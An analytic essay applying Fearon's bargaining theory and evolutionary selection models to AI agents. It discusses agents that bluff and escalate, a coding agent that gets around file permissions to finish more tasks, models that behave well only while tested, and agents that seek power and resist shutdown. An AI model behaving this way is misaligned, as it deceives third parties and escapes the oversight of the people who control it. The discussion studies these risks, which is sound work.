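Fearon considered three reasons why rational parties might fail to reach a split that both prefer to fighting. The first is private information that each side has a motive to misrepresent. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, and fighting would do each side damage worth 10. If A believes it would win 80% of the time, it will hold out for at least 70. If B believes it would win 60% of the time, it will hold out for at least 50. Together they want at least 120, so they fight.

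Two parties that disagree about who would win a fight could compare what they know, correct their estimates and find a deal. But each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has reason to believe the other. Sometimes a party would also weaken itself by revealing why it is strong. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were about even if Japan attacked at once. Fearon reports that nearly all historians of the case think Japan was willing to compromise. But Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and Japan would have made its plan less likely to work by explaining it.

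War is possible even when the two sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A does not know whether B's losses from fighting would be 10 or 30, and thinks there is a 60% chance that they would be 30. If A demands 70, B will give way either way. If A demands 90, B will give way if its losses would be 30 and fight if they would be 10. Fighting is worth 50 to A, so the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average. That is more than 70, so A demands 90 and accepts a 40% chance of war. B can insist that its losses would be small, but it would say so whether or not it was true, so A learns nothing. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

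The second reason is that the parties cannot commit to a deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can rely on a promise of peace. Tit-for-tat does not help them, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate. In the numerical example, suppose that A would win 75% of the time if it struck first and 45% of the time if B did. Striking first is then worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, but the prize is only 100, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubted that an advantage in striking first has caused many wars by itself, and thought it more likely that it makes other disputes harder to settle.

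He thought a change in the balance of power mattered more often. Suppose that A and B must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year. A has a 30% chance of winning a war now but would have a 90% chance next year. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner takes everything still to be divided.

- If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
- If B waits, A can demand the whole prize next year, because fighting then would be worth nothing to B. The most that A can offer B this year is 100.

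So B attacks, which leaves A with an expected 50. Both would have done better with a deal that gave B all of this year's prize and 35 of next year's, for totals of 135 for B and 65 for A. The deal fails because next year A will be strong enough to keep the 35, and B knows it. B fears the peace it would have to accept later, not an attack. Neither side has misread the other's motives, and neither is unusually greedy. As Fearon puts it, "Lack of trust arises here from the situation".

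One of his examples is Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press them for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, extends the argument to the development of AI. If one state is about to build a system far more capable than any human, its rivals may expect to lose their bargaining power permanently and attack while they still can. The post deduces this risk from the model and does not measure it, but the argument does not assume that the leading state wants to conquer anyone.

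The third reason is that the prize may be indivisible. If one party must get everything and the other nothing, neither will accept nothing, because fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Fearon thought this explanation logically sound but weak, because the parties could compensate the loser with money or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, more than fighting is worth to either. But if B lost the draw, fighting would still be worth 30 to it, so the lottery works only if the loser keeps to the result. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) therefore concluded that such cases are really commitment problems, not a separate cause of war.

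Unlike the two states, the two charities have little to fear from a broken promise, because a court will enforce their settlement. But each may still hide weaknesses in its case, which may lead them to trial. Institutions can therefore remove one cause of conflict without removing another.

Fearon's argument proves that rational parties with no taste for fighting can end up fighting. His historical cases illustrate this but do not establish how many wars began this way. He allowed that irrational leaders also matter, as do leaders who benefit from war while others suffer for it. He also reported evidence against part of his theory. If hidden military strength often drove crises, leaders should sometimes take an opponent's firmness as a sign that their own side is less likely to win, but he knew of no clear case in which a leader did.

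### How much concern for others is enough?

Hume said that conflict needs both scarcity and limited generosity, and the prisoner's dilemma lets us calculate how limited the generosity has to be. In the earlier hospital example, a hospital that gives the other hospital's patients a weight *w* cooperates with a cooperating partner only if *w* is above 2/3. If the partner defects, a lower weight is enough for the hospital to cooperate.

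If the other hospital defects, cooperating is worth 5*w*, because the other hospital saves five patients and the cooperator saves none. Defecting is worth 1 + *w*, because each hospital saves one. Cooperating is better when 5*w* exceeds 1 + *w*, or when *w* is above 1/4.

| Weight on the other's patients | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate 3, defect 5 | Cooperate 0, defect 1 | Always defect |
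| 1/2 | Cooperate 4.5, defect 5 | Cooperate 2.5, defect 1.5 | Do the opposite of the other |
| 3/4 | Cooperate 5.25, defect 5 | Cooperate 3.75, defect 1.75 | Always cooperate |

Between 1/4 and 2/3, each hospital now cares enough to yield to a determined rival, because a bidding war would waste too many lives, but not enough to hold back when the rival is holding back. In the stable outcomes, one hospital bids and the other yields, and each would rather be the one that bids. (Biologists call a contest with this structure Hawk-Dove.) So the two hospitals still disagree about which of them will yield. Each gains by convincing the other that it never will, which is the kind of bluffing that Fearon described.

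If neither hospital can predict the other, both may choose at random. The random choice is stable when each cooperates with probability (4*w* − 1)/(1 + *w*). Even if each values the other's patients half as much as its own (*w* = 1/2), this probability is two-thirds, so both defect one time in nine. When that happens, they save two patients in total instead of the six they could have saved.

Changing the rules can end the conflict without changing anyone's motives. Suppose a regulator caps bids, so that a hospital that defects on a cooperating partner saves four patients instead of five. Cooperating then beats defecting against a cooperator when 3 + 3*w* exceeds 4, and against a defector when 4*w* exceeds 1 + *w*. Both conditions hold when *w* is above 1/3. Two hospitals that each give the other's patients a weight of 1/2 will therefore cooperate under the cap, but may end up in a bidding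 war without it. Without the cap, their weights would have to rise above 2/3 to get the same result. The conflict therefore depends on both the motives and the rules, and a large enough change in either would end it.

### Loyal agents of different principals

An AI agent that buys for one of these hospitals takes the hospital's place in the table. A perfectly loyal agent values each outcome as its hospital does, including the weight the hospital gives to other people's patients. Two loyal agents therefore play the same game as the hospitals and have the same reasons to defect. An agent more generous than its hospital would cooperate where the hospital wanted it to defect, and the hospital could fairly complain that it lost two patients as a result.

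Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. They argue that aligning agents with the different actors they serve will not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. By conflict they mean any outcome, among parties whose goals partly overlap, that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This definition covers overfishing as well as fighting. They expect agents to enter contests that people now avoid because they take too much effort. An assistant could, for instance, reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later and cancel the rest. The assistant needs no new motive to do this, since the user might do the same by hand if it were less tedious.

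Delegation could also help. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems might find compromises that people overlook, monitor agreements or act as mediators. In Fearon's terms, a monitor would make some promises believable. But an agent can also add hostility of its own. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models showed some escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Conflicting interests between the nations do not fully explain this. The models may have learned it partly from the way people write about international crises. However, a simulation with no lives at stake is weak evidence of what an agent would do for a real government.

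If two agents instead share a single goal, so that they rank every possible outcome in the same order, neither can gain by lying to the other or breaking a promise, since any outcome that is better for one is better for both. They can clash only because they believe different things or fail to coordinate. For example, one agent might think the machines should go to the north of the city, where it expects the outbreak to peak, while the other expects the peak in the south. Each might then obstruct the other to save more lives. Both have good reason to share their evidence, and doing so should settle many such disputes, though perhaps not all, because even honest reasoners can draw different conclusions from complicated evidence.

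To test a failure of coordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both models were supposed to clear a path, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers built the incompatibility in, so the result shows that a shared goal is not enough to prevent failure, but not how common the problem is. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the two drivers could not exchange messages, which would have let them agree on a side.

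Hammond and colleagues expect coordination failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect the same of conflict between agents with different goals, because a more capable agent may be better at getting what the person or organisation it acts for wants from everyone else.

Agents with matching goals do not necessarily share a goal. Suppose two copies of the same model are each told, in identical words, to get ventilators for their own hospital. One copy succeeds when ventilators arrive at the first hospital, and the other when they arrive at the second. Hammond and colleagues draw the same distinction between two agents who both want a prize that only one can win and two teammates who win or lose together.

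### Does this only move the selfishness to the principal?

A defender of premise 1 might reply that loyal agents clash because their principals are selfish. When a trading firm wants its rivals' money and its software goes after it, the conflict still comes from human greed. This must often be true. Companies that deploy agents mostly want profit, and we can learn little from an agent that haggles for a greedy company about what agents would do for anyone else.

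To test the reply, suppose that the directors of the two charities are altruists who take no salary and have given away their savings. Each instructs an AI agent to secure as much of the legacy as it can. Each agent then has reason to overstate its charity's case and hide the weak points, and the dispute may well go to court, where the lawyers' fees would come out of money meant for disabled children. Neither director has a selfish motive that could explain the conflict. It arises because they care about different children, which is Hume's confined generosity.

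The defender can answer that preferring one's own group is a kind of selfishness too. Premise 1, which fails on the narrow meaning of "selfish", then becomes much more plausible, because the charities' dispute counts as selfish. But premise 3 becomes false for most of the AI systems that companies sell, because a system that serves one customer, hospital or charity is designed to prefer its own group.

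Even fully impartial people would still have some disputes. Two donors who care equally about everyone alive might disagree about how to use a vacant building. One is convinced that it should become a malaria clinic, and the other that a school would do more good over fifty years. Each expects the world to be worse if the other gets the building, so each has a reason to outbid the other or to keep quiet about evidence that favours the other's plan. Hume thought that if people cared for everyone as for themselves, they would have no use for rules of property. He seems to have assumed that they would also agree about what was good for everyone.

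### Agents that can verify each other's promises

Software may be able to deal with Fearon's causes of conflict better than people and governments can, because one program can, in principle, inspect another, whereas a person cannot prove what he will do tomorrow. Hammond and colleagues suggest that advanced AI systems may be able to use new kinds of credible commitment and mutual transparency. Game theorists have studied such ideas since the 1980s.

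The simplest version solves the prisoner's dilemma even if neither hospital gives any weight to the other's patients. Each hospital hands its decision to a program that can read the other hospital's program. The program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise it defects. If both hospitals submit this program, each saves three patients. If one hospital submits a different program, the other's program defects and the hospital that switched saves at most one patient, so neither can gain by switching.

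Verification could also deal with some private information. In the example where fighting might do B either 10 or 30 in damage, a B facing only 10 would gladly prove it, and A would then demand 70 instead of 90. If B offered no proof, A could infer that the damage would be 30 and demand 90. B would accept either demand, so there would be no war. Verification would have helped Japan less in 1904, because its private information was partly a plan of attack.

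Hammond and colleagues caution that most of this work is still theoretical. Inspecting the weights of an AI agent built on a language model does not reliably show what it will do, unlike reading a short program with one clear rule. Companies would also hesitate to let a rival's agent examine their own. And an agent can commit only to what it controls. In the two-year example, A's agent could sincerely promise to hand over 35 next year, but A could replace the agent in the meantime, so B would need assurance about A as well as the agent.

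Similar agents might cooperate without formal proof. An agent that faces a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably choose as it does. If the chance of a matching choice is *r*, cooperating is worth 3*r* on average and defecting is worth *r* + 5(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists endorse this reasoning. Others reply that an agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, and that defecting saves more patients whatever the copy does. Whether copies cooperate in this situation therefore depends on how they reason.

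The ability to commit also makes threats more effective. In the dispute over a prize of 100, suppose A's agent can prove that it will never accept less than 69. B must then choose between accepting 31 and fighting a war worth 30 to B, so it gives in. But B can also deploy an agent that commits itself. If that agent has bound itself to accept no less than 49 before either agent inspects the other, the two demands add up to 118. Neither agent can back down, so they will fight over a prize that both principals would have preferred to share.

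## How selection produces selfish traits, in nature and in AI

Loyal agents can clash because their principals want the same thing. Selection is a slower source of conflict. If companies and customers tend to keep the more ruthless AI systems, AI as a whole becomes more ruthless without anyone planning it. This process can count as natural selection, because biologists define the term broadly enough to include things without genes. That weakens Zador and LeCun's reason for dismissing the risk, which was that AI systems never went through natural selection.

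### Lewontin's conditions and Hamilton's rule

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's influential 1970 definition of natural selection. It requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring tend to inherit their parents' advantages and disadvantages. Wherever these three conditions hold, the more successful variants become more common.

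Suppose that half of the vervet monkeys in a population give alarm calls and half stay silent, that callers leave 1.9 offspring on average and silent monkeys 2.1, and that offspring behave as their parents did. Callers then fall to 27% of the population after ten generations and to under 5% after thirty. Every monkey would be safer among callers, but calling still declines because the silent monkeys hear the calls too.

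Yet vervets do call, and in 1964 the biologist William Hamilton offered an explanation for this kind of behaviour. A gene that leads an animal to help its relatives can spread because those relatives may carry copies of it. According to Hamilton's rule, such a gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

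Suppose that calling costs a monkey 0.2 offspring on average and gains 0.5 for each monkey that hears it.

- One full sister in earshot: 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than 0.2, so calling spreads.
- One half-sister: 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125, so calling dies out.
- Four cousins: 4 × 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.25, so calling spreads.

The relatedness *r* plays much the same role as the weight *w* that one hospital gave to the other's patients, but it works without the monkeys caring about each other or calculating anything. Among strangers *r* is close to zero, so a tendency to help them spreads only if the helper gets something back.

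### Hawks and doves

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours helping. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals of the same species so often stop short of a serious fight. Their work led to the standard model of such contests, the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4 extra offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury means 10 fewer offspring. A dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so they average −3. Two doves each get the prize half the time, so they average 2.

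| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

If only 10% of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 3.3 and a dove 1.8, so hawks become more common. If 70% are hawks, a hawk averages −0.9 and a dove 0.6, so hawks become rarer. The two types do equally well, at 1.2 each, when 40% are hawks:

- Hawk: 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2
- Dove: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

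The share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury. A prize of 8 would raise the share to 80%, and a prize at least as large as the harm would leave only hawks. Food is worth more to an animal when it is scarce, so scarcity can make a population more aggressive through selection alone.

The model defines a hawk only as a type that keeps fighting, without reference to motive, so the same table would apply to beetles or rival strains of bacteria if their contests had these payoffs. If all the animals were doves, each would average 2 instead of 1.2. But a single hawk born among them would average nearly 4, and its descendants would multiply. The model assumes that animals meet at random and never change tactics, whereas real animals often size each other up first, which lets the weaker one leave unhurt.

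### From animals to firms

The economist Armen Alchian extended this reasoning to business in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profit, but Alchian objected that firms cannot do so when they cannot foresee the results of their decisions. Even so, firms that make losses close, and others imitate the survivors. He imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where motorists will still be driving later, even though none of them planned their route. Similarly, an industry may look as if greedy, far-sighted people ran it when the survivors were merely lucky.

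In Alchian's account, firms only have to do better than their actual rivals, so selection need not produce the best possible firm. Selection also stops working when losses don't force firms to close, for example because a government or a wealthy investor covers them.

In the blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes what such competition destroys. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each makes $700. Then one owner, Steve, switches his off. He makes $999 and everyone else makes $699, so others copy him. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve makes $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the owners who still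 filter make $300.

The lake is a social dilemma, since switching off a filter always saves its owner $299. With selection, even owners who love clean water may not matter in the end, because they go out of business or sell to people like Steve. Alexander argued that intense competition tends to remove anything people value that doesn't help them compete. He also listed things that slow the loss, including spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination. He chose his cases because values were lost in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often values survive.

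### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs, and copy whatever works for their rivals. Some systems will spread further than others, because more people will buy or imitate them.

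Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biologists' sense, which implies no intention. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. He attributes about a quarter of cub deaths to infanticide. A gene that made males care for all cubs would soon disappear. He also calls it selfish, in many cases, when an AI automates a task and leaves someone unemployed, but this stretches the word a long way, since it would also apply to a tractor that replaces farm workers.

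In Hendrycks's better example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones. It may seldom use those, but it will do better whenever breaking the law gives it an advantage. Companies and armies that hold back will fall behind those that don't. The pressure to win makes companies hand more decisions to AI and check fewer of them. He adds that successful agents will seek power and avoid shutdown because both help with their goals, which is the same instrumental reasoning as the coffee robot's.

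This could happen quickly. Suppose that 10% of the agents in a market are willing to break the law and that their numbers grow 5% faster per round than the rest. They make up half the market after 45 rounds. If each round is a human generation, that takes over a thousand years, but if companies replace their agents every month, it takes less than four. Hendrycks makes the same point about speed, and says that what counts is how many generations pass. Enforcement can reverse this growth. If fines turn the 5% advantage into a 5% disadvantage, the lawbreakers shrink to about 1% of the market over the same 45 rounds.

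Lewontin's conditions are therefore not enough to show that selection will make AIs selfish. They imply that successful variants become more common, but not which variants succeed. A market in which everyone bought only honest agents would also meet them. Hendrycks's argument also depends on the claim that natural selection tends to favour selfishness. He acknowledges that it can produce cooperation, as in ants, but thinks the conditions that produce it will be missing between AIs and people. Much of his evidence comes from lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without human breeders selecting their traits.

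### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to cover dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only when nobody is doing the selecting. Dogs varied in temperament, inherited it and differed in how many puppies they had, so dog breeding met Lewontin's conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient rather than selfish, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

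Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, Boudry and Friederich add that selection can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit traits from one or two parents with small random changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from rival companies, redesign large parts of a system at once and have some idea of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich care most about who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which members breed, and AI meets that test because developers decide which systems to build, release and retire. Developers also try to weed out systems that deceive or seek power. But domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed systems to be lethal, as people have bred fighting dogs.

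Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI systems would have "gone feral" if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They expect that the survivors would resist being switched off, much as Hendrycks predicts.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not produce selfish AI. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because an airline with a bad safety record loses customers. The security failures exposed by the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and its designers understand it less well.

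The airline comparison has another weakness. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. A hospital that uses an AI agent to bid for ventilators wants the agent to be safe for the hospital, but it has much less reason to reject an agent that bluffs other hospitals or persuades suppliers to break contracts with them. Customers will probably select for loyalty to themselves, which doesn't protect anyone else.

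### Tame foxes

Breeders can produce tameness by selecting for it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes in Novosibirsk. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who ran it after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment began with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, repeating the test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old. Typically, no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females bred. The staff did not train the foxes and kept human contact short, so that any change would come from inheritance.

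The tamest foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. They made up 18% of pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth and 70 to 80% by the late 1990s. The institute also bred a line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became aggressive. Boudry and Friederich would predict this. Later critics pointed out that the founding stock descended from foxes that Canadian farmers had already bred for decades, so the experiment did not start with wild animals. That affects claims about how quickly floppy ears and spotted coats appeared more than it affects the result for tameness.

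Belyaev had advantages that an AI company lacks. He selected only for tameness, measured it directly, and could reject 95% of his males. He also had no competitors who could put him out of business by breeding fiercer foxes with more fur. An AI company also wants systems that are useful, cheap and popular, so obedience is only one of several traits it selects for.

### Hens that killed their cage-mates

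Breeders who select hens for egg production can favour aggression without meaning to. Hens kept several to a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen that drives the others away from the food has more of it to turn into eggs. A breeder who keeps the best layer in each cage may therefore be choosing the most aggressive hen.

In a study reported in 1996, the geneticist William Muir tried another method. He housed each cockerel's daughters together, with their beaks untrimmed, and kept or rejected each family according to how the whole group did. Annual deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth. Unselected hens that lived alone, where no other hen could peck them, died at about the same rate, 9.1%. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because the hens lived longer.

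Muir and James Craig also compared this line with a commercial strain that breeders had selected for individual egg production. With twelve hens with untrimmed beaks to a cage, 89% of the commercial hens died, against 54% of unselected hens and 20% of Muir's. The selection method may not explain the whole difference, because the commercial strain had a different history, and farmers usually trimmed beaks, so its breeders had little reason to notice which hens pecked. Muir's later work on quail compared the two methods more directly. Deaths rose in a line that he selected on each bird's own weight, and the birds did not get heavier. They did get heavier in a line for which he also took account of each bird's effect on its cage-mates.

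Hamilton's rule helps explain Muir's results with hens. The hens in each cage had the same father, so their relatedness was at least 1/4, and a gene that made a hen attack the others would often have destroyed copies of itself. Muir's method combined selection between groups with selection among kin, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

So breeders can produce aggression they did not want, even with complete control over which animals breed. This counts against the claim in *The Selfish Machine?* that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". The breeders wanted eggs from living hens, but what they got depended on which numbers they compared when they chose the next generation. Boudry and Friederich mention crops that became poisonous when breeders were selecting for something else, as often happened with potatoes. They attribute this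 to ignorance about genes and deny that it favours selfishness, but in the hens, selection for individual output did favour it.

Muir's remedy was to judge each hen by how its whole cage performed. He could do that because he owned all the hens. A company could similarly score its AI agents on the whole team's results, which would discourage them from undermining each other. But the company has little reason to include the results of its competitors' agents in the score.

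### Selection among twenty language models

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether language models can acquire an unwanted trait in a similar way. They set up populations of twenty agents that all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve an arithmetic problem that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable agents.

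One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Nobody told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback, and they had no memory between rounds, so they could not have been scheming. In a third condition, the program removed two agents at random each round to show the effect of the rewording alone. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

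| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each round under the per-token charge and went bankrupt in the fifth. Selection for short answers is therefore unsurprising, but accuracy also collapsed, even though the market neither charged nor paid for it. When agents were removed at random, accuracy if anything drifted upwards, so the rewording does not explain the collapse.

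George Price, who helped to start the work on hawks and doves, also wrote an equation that describes what happened. If copies are faithful, the average value of a trait changes in one generation by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves (counting itself if it survives), the bars denote averages, and the covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose that two accurate agents leave 0 and 1 copies and two inaccurate agents leave 1 and 2. The average number of copies is 1 and the covariance is −0.25, so accuracy falls from one-half to one-quarter. The equation contains no term for why the accurate agents left fewer copies. In the experiment the reason was length. Working through a sum step by step takes more tokens and gives better answers, and across all the agents accuracy and token use had a correlation of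 0.82. A rule that removed wordy agents could hardly avoid removing accurate ones.

The inaccurate agents spread by collecting 100 units for answers that were mostly useless, which comes close to a selfish trait, though there was no real customer to lose anything. The researchers also chose two traits they knew went together. The experiment shows that what happened with the hens can also happen with language models, within 25 rounds. It doesn't show how often deception or aggression goes along with what real customers pay for. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained for audience approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully. A sensible customer would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, but would find it much harder to notice an agent bluffing a third party, and would be less likely to mind.

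### Evolvable AI and its critics

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument over domestication in a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. Boudry and Friederich had drawn nearly the same distinction between domestication and going feral. But Müller, Szathmáry and Steels think that even breeding may go wrong with AI.

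Farmers, they argue, bred animals for coats, milk and meat, none of which made the animals harder to control. AI developers breed for intelligence. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* puts the point, thousands of years of breeding made animals more controllable, but selection for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades and that these are no harder to control than they were. (He later condensed the essay into a commentary for the same journal.)

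The claim that AI systems will be more able to deceive is easier to accept than the claim that they will be more likely to. A chess program deals only with its board, so it is a poor guide to systems that can write emails and computer code. But a system that is able to deceive will not necessarily tend to, and selection will increase that tendency only if deceptive systems do better on whatever the selectors measure. Suppose one coding agent stops and asks when it lacks permission to open a file, and finishes 80 tasks out of 100, while another finds a way around the restriction and finishes 90. A company that counts only finished tasks will keep the second, but one that also checks how each agent got the files may keep the first. The hens suggest that a trait can change a great deal even when the breeder does not count it, and the foxes suggest that breeders can bring a trait under control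 by including it in what they count.

### Many breeders with different tastes

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anybody can copy and modify the model. Users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. The three authors think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

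Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Nobody ran a central breeding programme for medieval crops or for most dogs, and thousands of people with different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He thinks this makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type.

That answer works well where tastes differ, as they did among dog owners, but many users of AI agents all want to get more for themselves. If ten thousand companies each pick the negotiating agent that wins them the best terms, each has its own reason to pick one that bluffs well. Separate selectors also find it hard to change course together. A single breeder who dislikes the result can change the criterion, as Muir did, but a company that alone stops using its best bluffing agent loses money to the others, just as a fish farmer does if he alone runs his filter.

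### Selection for engagement

A developer may select for obedience, and someone else may later select for a different trait. The paper's examples are platforms that select for engagement (the time and attention users give a product) and adversaries who select for the ability to attack. This later selection can bring back selfish traits that the developer had removed.

Boudry agrees that this can do harm and compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. But he objects to calling the trait selfish, because its purpose is to make the company a profit. In his view, saying that an engaging AI manipulates its users is like saying that poodles' genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs.

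Boudry is right about where the purpose comes from. But a system can behave selfishly on someone else's behalf, for example by keeping people up at night for its owner's benefit, and this harms users no matter whose purpose it serves. A platform that keeps whichever version holds people longest may also end up with flattery, false urgency or quarrels that nobody intended. Boudry describes current AI systems as obedient to the point of being annoyingly sycophantic. He offers this as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated them, but it may equally be an unwanted result of rewarding systems for pleasing people.

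### Testing by outward behaviour

Breeders judge animals by what they can see. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that developers will have to judge complex AI systems the same way, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. It adds that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this risk worse. Boudry concedes that opaque systems carry some risk, but responds that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics, and that all breeding was like this until recently.

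Scale makes AI different from dogs here. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but ten million uses would produce about 100 disasters. A dog that bites once in its life harms one person, and its puppies inherit its temper only approximately, whereas every copy of a model has exactly the same fault.

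An AI system might also recognise the test, as Belyaev's foxes could not, and behave well until it is over. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. They add that, in a Darwinian account, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

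But the selfishness could come from training on human writing, in which case selection would only have to sort the variants. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 variants misbehave, 45 of them openly and 5 only when nobody is watching. Testing removes the 45. This is a success for domestication, since the share that misbehaves falls from 5% to about 0.5%, but the tests cannot catch any of the misbehaving variants that remain. Whether the process continues depends on whether developers find better tests before they breed from the survivors. In Boudry's favour, developers have usually retrained models when they caught them deceiving, and he cites evidence that models score better on alignment tests with each release. However, scores would improve if models became more honest or if they became better at passing tests.

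### What happens without a breeder

Everyone in this exchange thinks selection without human control would be dangerous, and an experiment with digital organisms shows why. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. He put in one 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The simulated machine sometimes made copying errors and flipped random bits, and when the memory filled up it deleted programs, mostly the oldest. Ray set these rules but did not choose which programs survived.

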